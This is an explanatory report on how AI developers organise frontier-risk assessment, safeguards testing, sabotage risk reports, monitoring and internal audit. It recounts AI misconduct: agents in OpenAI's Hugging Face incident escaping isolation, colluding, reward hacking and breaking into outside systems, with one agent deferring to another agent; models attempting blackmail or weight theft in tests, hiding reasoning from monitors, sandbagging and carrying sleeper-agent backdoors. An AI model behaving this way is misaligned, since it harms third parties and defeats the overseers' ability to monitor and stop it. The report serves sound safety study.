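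Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, tracks AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, starting with help in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under the first version, from February 2025, staff would assess a model before and after adding safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. Those officers, or people they chose, would make the final decision. Staff had to argue in the recommendation that the risk was no higher than medium and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

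Microsoft already had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and an AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. The framework added catastrophic risk to their work, which also covers privacy, fairness, ordinary product safety and many other subjects. Microsoft also publishes annual reports on responsible AI, but these cover the whole programme and can't replace a risk determination for a particular model.

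Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and is part of a company-wide responsible AI programme. If a model exceeds a threshold, the team that tested it must report this to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment.

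Because the chief security officer and the lawyers receive reports, people outside the model's development team learn of a serious result. But under the framework, they receive a report only once testers conclude that the model has exceeded the threshold. A borderline result, which may need the most independent judgement, might not reach them this way.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) describes how Amazon applied the framework to the model. Amazon's staff combined automated tests, attacks by specialists and studies of how much the model helped people, and concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release. The assessment has a similar purpose to Meta's reports, so a company doesn't need a separate preparedness department to produce such an assessment.

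### Does a dedicated team work better?

Meta and Microsoft make the most useful comparison. Meta's team can specialise in catastrophic risks, follow a model through training and build experience across releases. Its two main reports of 2026 show how the company's view of cyber risk changed in three months. They also include results that make Muse Spark look worse than its competitors.

Meta's team works inside the division that builds the models. Microsoft gives the work to an established governance office, which can put more distance between developers and decision-makers. The office also has procedures and contacts across the company that a new team would have to create. Its disadvantage is that its staff must divide their attention between the risk of a rare catastrophe and problems that affect customers every day.

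On the public evidence, Meta's arrangement has produced the more useful assessments. This doesn't prove that its decisions are better, because an executive could still overrule the people who wrote a detailed report. It would make sense to combine a specialist team that tests the models with an executive outside the development division who decides whether to release them.

### What Chinese filing rules require

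China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a service that can influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

The standard's 31 safety risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and harm to people's rights. To test for them, staff need a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a manual check of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

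These rules explain much of the difference between Chinese and American safety work. To offer a public service, a Chinese company needs staff who can build question banks, screen training data and keep a model's answers within legal limits. The filing rules give it less reason to find out whether the model could help a skilled attacker.

The two tasks can call for opposite methods. Staff preparing a filing want the model to refuse forbidden questions, while staff evaluating capabilities want a version that answers them, to see what information it can provide. A model could pass the filing test by refusing 95% of dangerous questions and still contain all the information a weapons maker needs. This matters especially for Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

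The filing rules also don't cover research or internal use that involves no service to the public. A model helping a company's own engineers could therefore create a risk that goes unexamined in the filing process.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control and misuse of knowledge about weapons. But it is guidance, and it doesn't set a capability threshold that a company must test for before a launch.

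### A Chinese framework and a set of industry promises

The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework came from outside the main companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Its "yellow line" gives early warning of a dangerous ability, and its "red line" marks a risk that developers shouldn't accept.

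Researchers at the laboratory applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in a technical report the same month. No model crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Several American companies reached a similar conclusion about their own models in 2025.

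In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a public platform that monitors risks from models by leading developers in China and elsewhere, so outsiders can learn something about a Chinese model's dangerous abilities even if its developer publishes no assessment. However, outside testers usually work with a finished model, and the developer has no duty to act on their results.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, improve transparency and support research on advanced risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments earlier that year, these didn't include risk thresholds, so they set no point at which staff should hold a model back.

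### What four Chinese companies disclose

Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories, had still not published its own framework by mid-2026. Alibaba splits safety work between its Qwen developers and a central security team. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Outsiders can learn something about Alibaba's safeguards from these models, but not how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

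The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but DeepSeek has published some safety tests. In its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. It reported better results when it added a separate system to control risks, but people who download the weights don't have to use that system.

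The same month, the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had also tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks but hadn't published the results. The report provides little evidence of how good the tests were, but it is a reason not to assume that a Chinese company without a public assessment has done none.

In October 2026, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

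Changing the training data was a reasonable choice for a model whose weights Moonshot planned to publish, and did on November 4. Removing a model's refusals can't recover knowledge it never learned, but a user can supply the missing material or train the model on it. Much of a model's hacking ability also comes from general programming skill. At 81%, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far more capable than its predecessor.

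The decision also shows that someone at Moonshot measured a dangerous ability and accepted a less capable product to reduce it. People at OpenAI or Meta would recognise this as a preparedness team's work. Outsiders can't tell from the score alone who made the choice, or what result would have led the company to keep the weights private.

### Responsible offices and approvers compared

"Unclear" in this table means that public evidence doesn't settle the point. The company may still have someone in the role.

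| Developer | Responsible office | Approver | Recent published assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, supported by a preparedness team | Chief AI Officer or the director | Muse Wonder, October 2026: moderate or lower risk with safeguards |
| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | Unclear | Grok 4.1, November 2025: lied just under half the time on an honesty test |
| Microsoft | AI governance programme | Executive officers or their delegates, under the 2025 version | Unclear |
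| Amazon | Model developers and the responsible AI programme | Senior leadership if a model exceeds a threshold | Nova Premier, 2025: safe for public release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own researchers, using a framework written with Concordia AI | Unclear | Study of Chinese and foreign models, July 2025: none crossed a red line |
| Zhipu | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen developers and a company-wide security team | Unclear | Unclear |
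| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | R1, September 2025: moderate safety without added controls |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026: 81% on a hacking test after data removal |

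## How did the work grow to cover safeguards and misalignment?

At first, frontier-risk assessment teams mostly had to show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. If a model failed at the hard parts of making a weapon, its refusals mattered little, because someone who got past them would gain almost nothing. That argument began to fail in 2025, when several developers could no longer rule out that their best models would give novices real help with a biological weapon. Teams then also had to show that their safeguards would prevent misuse. Soon they had to consider what a model might do without being asked, and in 2026 OpenAI learned that it needed to know this long before a launch.

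### How staff test safeguards

The most direct way to test safeguards is to have experts try to get answers the system should refuse to give. The experts need to know the subject well enough to tell a working procedure from one that only sounds plausible. A bounty opens the task to many more people. The most serious jailbreaks work on a wide range of requests, since a trick that extracts one answer is rarely enough to complete a long project.

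Staff also test classifiers on large sets of requests, counting the harmful requests they let through and the harmless ones they block. Making a classifier stricter usually means that it lets through fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

If a hypothetical classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The miss rate therefore means little unless staff also know what happens to people who keep trying. If the same classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests, and users send ten million harmless requests a day, it will block 10,000 of them daily.

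Cost limits which safeguards a company can run. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research papers, explains that using a language model as a classifier can double the cost of answering a request if the classifier is about as capable as the model it checks. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, add almost no cost because the main model produces that activity anyway. Combining the two can greatly reduce the cost and lower the error rate.

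These tests are harder to draw conclusions from than capability evaluations. Attackers adapt, so a failed attack shows only that these testers failed in the time they had. At Astra's launch, four outside companies found no serious new jailbreaks, but OpenAI's own staff did. If OpenAI had relied only on the outside companies, it would have overestimated its protections.

OpenAI accepts in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that no system can completely prevent misuse in cybersecurity without severely hampering people who defend networks. Staff therefore have to judge how much misuse is tolerable.

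The work needs people who are good at breaking systems, which is a different skill from writing biology questions. It also needs engineers who know how the product runs, because even an excellent classifier offers no protection where someone has switched it off. Classifiers were switched off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for almost a year.

### Anthropic's first sabotage risk report

Safeguards against misuse assume that a person is trying to do harm. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report and acknowledged that the company's policy had so far applied mainly to misuse. The pilot was practice for later obligations, since Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold that would have required a report. OpenAI also widened its scope. In 2025 it still treated a model's resistance to shutdown as a research topic, but by May 2026 it included loss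 of control in the framework it wrote for new legal requirements.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report set a precedent, as the forum post *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* said. The post also called it the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, which is debatable because Google DeepMind's researchers made a narrower argument of the same kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same year.

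No single test could show that Opus 4 wouldn't commit sabotage, so Anthropic (2025) built its argument on three general claims about the model:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

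Staff then examined nine routes to a catastrophe, such as the model deliberately doing safety research badly, corrupting the training data of later models, or skewing decisions inside a major government. For each route, they weighed what the model could do, what it seemed inclined to do, and how likely people were to catch it. They were least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to damage Anthropic, but that route was also the furthest from a catastrophe. They concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and gave no probability because they didn't think they understood the routes well enough to agree on one.

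In one experiment behind the second claim, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When the model reasoned at length before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting might have made the model more skilled at sabotage.

For the third claim, staff ran well over a dozen kinds of test and spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model. In extreme invented scenarios, it sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its own weights. It nearly always did so openly. Anthropic found this reassuring, reasoning that if the model had also been making subtler attempts, some would have been clumsy enough to notice.

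This reasoning depends heavily on the model's limited ability. Anthropic said it could trust its tests of Opus 4's goals partly because the model wasn't skilled enough to subvert them, and it expected models in the fairly near future to be capable of subverting many of the tests. By the time Anthropic published the report, it had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the conclusion didn't cover.

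### What METR disputed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly objected to the idea that a model would have to reason in writing to conceal a goal. A model might act on a bad aim by something closer to instinct, or learn during training to recognise tests without mentioning them, and staff who read its reasoning would see no sign of this.

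METR was also unimpressed by exercises in which Anthropic's auditors found flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them gave little assurance that the auditors would catch rare or sophisticated ones.

METR's most useful contribution was to ask whether Anthropic's training had, in effect, penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which could teach it to leave them out. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It blamed internal miscommunication. The error mattered because much of the case depended on the model's written reasoning being informative.

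METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed only one interview. It accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because earlier models had caused no such trouble and Opus 4 had limited abilities.

A sabotage assessment needs alignment researchers, who can audit a model's behaviour and know what its training rewarded. It also needs people who know the company's defences. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data, and the difficulty depends on what precautions are in place.

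### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that should have worked separately began to share discoveries and divide up the work. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

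The models attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while looking for answers to the test. This was a form of "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit in a way its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some kept going on the mistaken assumption that the scoring also checked how they had found it.

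Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. A tester who sampled only those agents would have been reassured. Another agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after a different agent told it to.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response didn't know that agents were communicating. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

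A launch assessment couldn't have prevented this, because the model was never a candidate for launch. The danger came from a capability evaluation, which is the assessment teams' basic tool. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that running the same test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Testers still need to run models with reduced safeguards, so they need a safe place to do it.

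Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining part of the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period includes the break-in, but not the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

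### What OpenAI then required

Before July, OpenAI monitored many frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the models escaped. On August 18, it announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Probes check every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff from safety, security and research then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could continue for about an hour.

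The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the work it covers. The increase in OpenAI's total inference compute is smaller. If monitored work made up half of the total, for example, monitoring would add 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its inference is monitored.

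OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate how well the system works, because staff had used their knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour.

A fairer test came on September 20. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training got past its isolation that day and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. The software was quick enough, but if this was one of the most serious alerts, the people took far longer than the half hour OpenAI had given them.

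OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It also has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control doesn't help if staff take two hours to give the order, so the company needs clear rules on who can stop an expensive run. It said in August that it was writing these rules.

This part of the job is more like running a security operations centre than writing a report for a launch. It needs security engineers and people on call at night.

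On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

### Assessing models that employees use

Between training and launch, employees often start using a model for their own work. It can then have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. A harmful action at this stage could affect the systems the company uses to build and monitor its models.

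On November 18, OpenAI described how it divides a model's life into three stages. The table follows 日本時事新聞's account.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

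A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before internal deployment, staff test its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests recreate past sessions from OpenAI's internal coding tool to see how the new model behaves. These sessions are good test material because real work contains fewer signs of a test than an invented story about blackmail.

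Once employees start using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. OpenAI also applies the same cyber and biological misuse classifiers that it uses for the public.

### Can tests show how a model will behave?

If a model produces a working attack on a browser, that proves it has the ability. The Hugging Face break-in likewise proves that one of OpenAI's models would attack an outside company in some circumstances. It is much harder to show that a model behaves well, because it also has to do so in situations nobody has tested.

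A model that behaves well in all 1,000 of its alignment tests could still fail in as many as about 0.3% of real tasks, or 3,000 in a million, even if the tests were a random sample of real use. They aren't a random sample, because the model may recognise them and act differently.

In one automated audit, Opus 4 gave clear written signs of recognising a test in about 5% of conversations, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour when it did. But if METR is right that a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, the true share could be much higher. OpenAI and Apollo Research had the same problem when they tried to train models out of scheming. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the models showed signs of knowing they were being tested, which cast doubt on the results.

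Capability tests have a similar problem because a model could fail on purpose. Anthropic argued that this would have been difficult for Opus 4 because the company had worked hard to train it to perform well. METR replied that training on short tasks might not prevent deliberate failure on long ones. Testers still have several ways to bring out an ability, including more training, but no equally good way to bring out behaviour that appears only when a model takes the situation to be real.

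The hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's software and instructions shows that a model's tendency to misbehave depends on the setting. A favourable result in a chat product therefore doesn't carry over to a training run or a hacking test.

In 2025, models' limited ability made up for many of these weaknesses, but this is becoming less true. Opus 4 gave itself away when told to do something in secret. A year later, Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. The two tests differed, but Anthropic could hardly cite limited ability for a model like Astra, as it did in 2025 for Opus 4.

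Evidence about a model's dispositions therefore can't yet support a risk determination as firmly as evidence about its abilities. It can support the narrower conclusion that a model is unlikely to do serious harm in a particular setting while people are watching and can stop it. In its November account, OpenAI similarly says that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation and monitoring.

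Monitoring a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent, according to an earlier OpenAI finding cited by The Next Web. The risk is greatest if the developer trains the model on what the monitor finds, which is why METR pressed Anthropic on that point. Staff can still test a monitor by trying to defeat it, as they would any other safeguard. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes doing this with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of the company's internal traffic.

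## Are these teams research groups or compliance offices?

Most of these teams do both. Their staff invent tests for abilities that no earlier model had, which is research. They also finish those tests in time for a launch, keep records and judge whether the company has met its own standards, which is closer to compliance. Combining the two makes good use of people with scarce technical skills, but staff who help build a model's protections may also judge whether those protections are good enough.

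### How the two kinds of work differ

| | Safety research group | Compliance office | Frontier-risk assessment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Find new ways to make models safe | Check that the company follows its rules | Judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice |
| Deadlines | The pace of the research | Launches, audits and the calendar | Mostly launches |
| Staff | Researchers, often with doctorates | Risk managers, lawyers and programme managers | Engineers, researchers and subject specialists |
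| Outputs | Papers and new methods | Records, approvals and reports of breaches | Tests, internal reports and system cards |
| Success | A finding that others can use | No broken rules, or prompt corrections | A conclusion that later evidence supports |
| Publication | Normal, within company limits | Rare | Partial, without dangerous or confidential details |

Job advertisements show what companies want these staff to do, although not how they spend their time. In *Head of Preparedness*, an advertisement for a $555,000 post, OpenAI asked for someone to lead "core Preparedness research" with a small team. The same person would revise the safety framework, make sure test results informed launch decisions, and turn the tests and safeguards into a process that could keep up with rapid product releases. Quartz described the job as "less about moral philosophy and more about industrial plumbing".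 OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise but not for a background in audit or compliance.

Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* shows the mixture of research and compliance even more clearly (FSF is the company's Frontier Safety Framework). Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus three years of research on AI safety or governance. One person would update the framework, help define its thresholds, judge whether safeguards were adequate for deployment, take part in launch reviews and write the public safety reports.

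Other jobs lean toward either research or compliance. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* mainly chooses new research directions and shows that they can work. Its *Program Manager, Safety* mainly tracks risks and safety reviews for each launch and builds repeatable processes.

Jobs on OpenAI's Preparedness team fall between research and compliance. The job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes the team as "a critical Safety Research team" but also as responsible for maintaining the framework. Whoever is hired for *Data Scientist, Preparedness* would find out why safeguards miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, and recommend fixes.

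In a 2025 job posting for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, Anthropic asked for strong programmers and required no experience in AI research or any particular risk. It told applicants that their code "determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". That was an exaggeration, since executives make the decision.

| Job | Company | Advertised salary |
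|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | OpenAI | $555,000 |
| Technical lead, safety research | OpenAI | $460,000–$555,000 |
| Data scientist, Preparedness | OpenAI | $347,000–$400,000 |
| Threat modeller, Preparedness | OpenAI | $325,000 |
| Research engineer, evaluations | Anthropic | $280,000–$425,000 |
| Research scientist, risk modelling and governance | Google DeepMind | $207,000–$300,000 (US range) |
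| Programme manager, safety | OpenAI | $162,000–$240,000 |

These jobs differ in seniority, and the advertisements come from different times, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, OpenAI offered its head of preparedness about as much as a leading safety researcher and more than twice as much as a programme manager. It seems to be paying mainly for technical skill. Most of the jobs also come with equity, which gives the people who assess a model a stake in the company's commercial success.

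### Deadlines and freedom to publish

An assessor has to report what the team knows by the launch date, while a researcher can repeat a failed experiment later. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous". Automation can save some time. Anthropic's evaluation engineers, for instance, built a system that cut part of their work from days to minutes. But automation can't speed up a laboratory study with human participants in the same way.

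Some assessment staff publish research. Google DeepMind's job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* listed publications at leading AI conferences as a preferred qualification. Anthropic describes its Frontier Red Team as a "technical research team", although the team is part of the company's policy organisation.

Staff have less control over a system card than over their own papers. OpenAI advertised for an editor to shape the cards and decide which caveats to highlight, working with researchers, lawyers and product marketing staff. It listed the job, *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, under marketing. OpenAI asked for rigour and honesty about uncertainty, and a good editor could make the cards much easier to understand. But product marketing staff have an interest in how a launch looks, so the researchers need the power to insist on a caveat.

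Researchers at AI companies aren't entirely free to publish. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains the model and applies it to AI companies:

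- **Risk-takers** provide the product and manage the dangers that come with it. In a bank, these would include the staff who make loans.
- **Overseers** help the risk-takers, but also monitor and challenge them. A bank's risk department does this.
- **Auditors** check the work of both groups and report to the board. They are independent of management.

Schuett counts the managers of research and product teams at an AI company as risk-takers. A team that only tested those managers' models and challenged their conclusions would be an overseer. But a team that also designs safeguards is managing the risk itself, which is a risk-taker's job. OpenAI's head of preparedness is responsible for both building safeguards and interpreting test results. The Preparedness data scientist would similarly improve classifiers and measure how well they work.

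Anthropic separates the roles differently. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes the staff who run evaluations and build safeguards as the company's first line of defence. The second is Evan Hubinger's team, Alignment Stress-Testing, which reviews their reports. On this view, testers need oversight too, because they are the ones claiming that a model is safe. That is a sensible addition to the bank's model, where the main worry is the person making the loan.

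The separation isn't complete, however. Hubinger helped review the pilot sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues, but Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, also advised the Responsible Scaling Officer and later led the rewriting of the policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, couldn't tell whether the officer was a decision-maker or an overseer, because the job includes both approving launches and making sure the company follows its policy.

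The research and compliance roles overlap partly because few people can do the work. Critics of the model in banking complain that risk departments often lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee. AI companies can avoid this by choosing overseers who could build the systems themselves. But the same critics found that overseers who work too closely with profit-seekers can come to share their attitude to risk.

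Schuett suggests that AI companies should generally avoid giving oversight duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of risk management as their job. This advice would be hard to follow where nobody else in the company can judge a biology test. A more practical rule would bar whoever builds a safeguard from writing the conclusion that it is good enough.

### The missing auditors

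Few AI companies describe anyone in the auditor's role. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve published safety frameworks. Seven of them, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, got zero for internal audit. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. The researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the risks from AI or only check that staff had followed procedure. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company with a zero may still have auditors who look at this work.

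Anthropic's *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, from 2024, describes plans for a single team to run evaluations, develop safety cases and provide "independent oversight and assurance". Combining these roles can easily weaken the auditor's, because someone who shares a team with the testers is badly placed to give independent assurance about the tests. Anthropic did plan some protections. The duties listed in its *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* included maintaining confidential channels for reporting problems and helping to investigate near misses.

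An auditor could also look at things that model tests don't cover. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies extended to decision-making or to whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. An audit of technical systems, which tests whether protections are working in live products, might have found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off for almost a year.

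There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and in a 2021 survey covering Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions reported using it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it helps companies control their risks. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than other managers did, though the study was small and relied on people's impressions.

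Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for internal audit but warns that it slows work down and that senior management can capture it. The three lines model is therefore better for spotting jobs that nobody is doing than for proving that a company with all three lines is safe.

### Why the work needs research

Assessors have no ready-made test for an ability that no model has had before. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. AI companies have to prepare for abilities that haven't appeared yet, and some of the possible harms would be irreversible. They can't work out what to measure by copying another industry's checklist.

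In job advertisements, Anthropic sought engineers to design tests for "capabilities that have never existed before", and OpenAI sought researchers to take responsibility for the "scientific validity" of its Preparedness tests. Even a good test needs replacing once most new models pass it, as some of the biology tests for Astra showed.

Research can also show that a method of assessment doesn't work. Hubinger's team sometimes deliberately trains a model to misbehave, then tests whether the usual methods fix it. *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes the "sleeper agents" study as the team's first big project. In that study, models inserted security flaws into code when told it was the following year, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

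This case shows that an assessor can't treat safety training as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour. A compliance officer who checked only that the training had taken place would have missed the problem. The case was artificial, though, and doesn't show that models develop hidden behaviour by themselves.

Running these teams like research groups has drawbacks. Researchers get more credit for creating a new test than for running an old one properly for the tenth time, and if every model gets a new test, nobody can compare results across models. Anthropic's late evaluations and missing elicitation techniques in 2024 were the kind of failures a routine checklist can catch.

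### Why the work needs rules and records

Without clear records, even a developer's own staff may not know whether it has kept its safety promises, a problem that better research wouldn't solve. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee couldn't tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

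Rules can also get busy people in different departments to work towards the same goal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how Anthropic protected its models against jailbreaks. Staff had to build classifiers into the live product, keep their running costs low, deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

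Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have become as resistant to these jailbreaks without something very like its policy. He helped develop the idea of such policies, so he has a reason to think well of them. But he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more credible.

A formal role can also give someone the authority to say no, but most of the advertised jobs don't. Anthropic advertised for a risk manager who could influence colleagues "with or without formal authority". A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, Madry's influence came more from him personally than from his post, and OpenAI could remove it by moving him.

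The main weakness of compliance is that people can follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Karnofsky warns that staff may do this when they think a requirement is unreasonable. Compliance can also take safety specialists away from more important work. In security, Anthropic's policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this focus may have led the company to neglect many smaller, less glamorous improvements.

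Strict rules can distort risk assessments. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for a team inside the company, because its staff will face more pressure to conclude that a rule doesn't apply when following it would be more burdensome.

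Companies can combine research and compliance. Researchers should be free to invent tests and look for failures. Once a launch is near, staff should run an agreed set of tests the same way each time, record any changes and the reasons for them, and give the results to someone who didn't build the safeguards.

### One central team or specialists in many

A central team can see how several risks combine. Before the Hugging Face break-in, people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem, but nobody had put them together. The incident supports the case for an overall view, but OpenAI had a head of Preparedness at the time, so filling that post doesn't guarantee that anyone will have that view.

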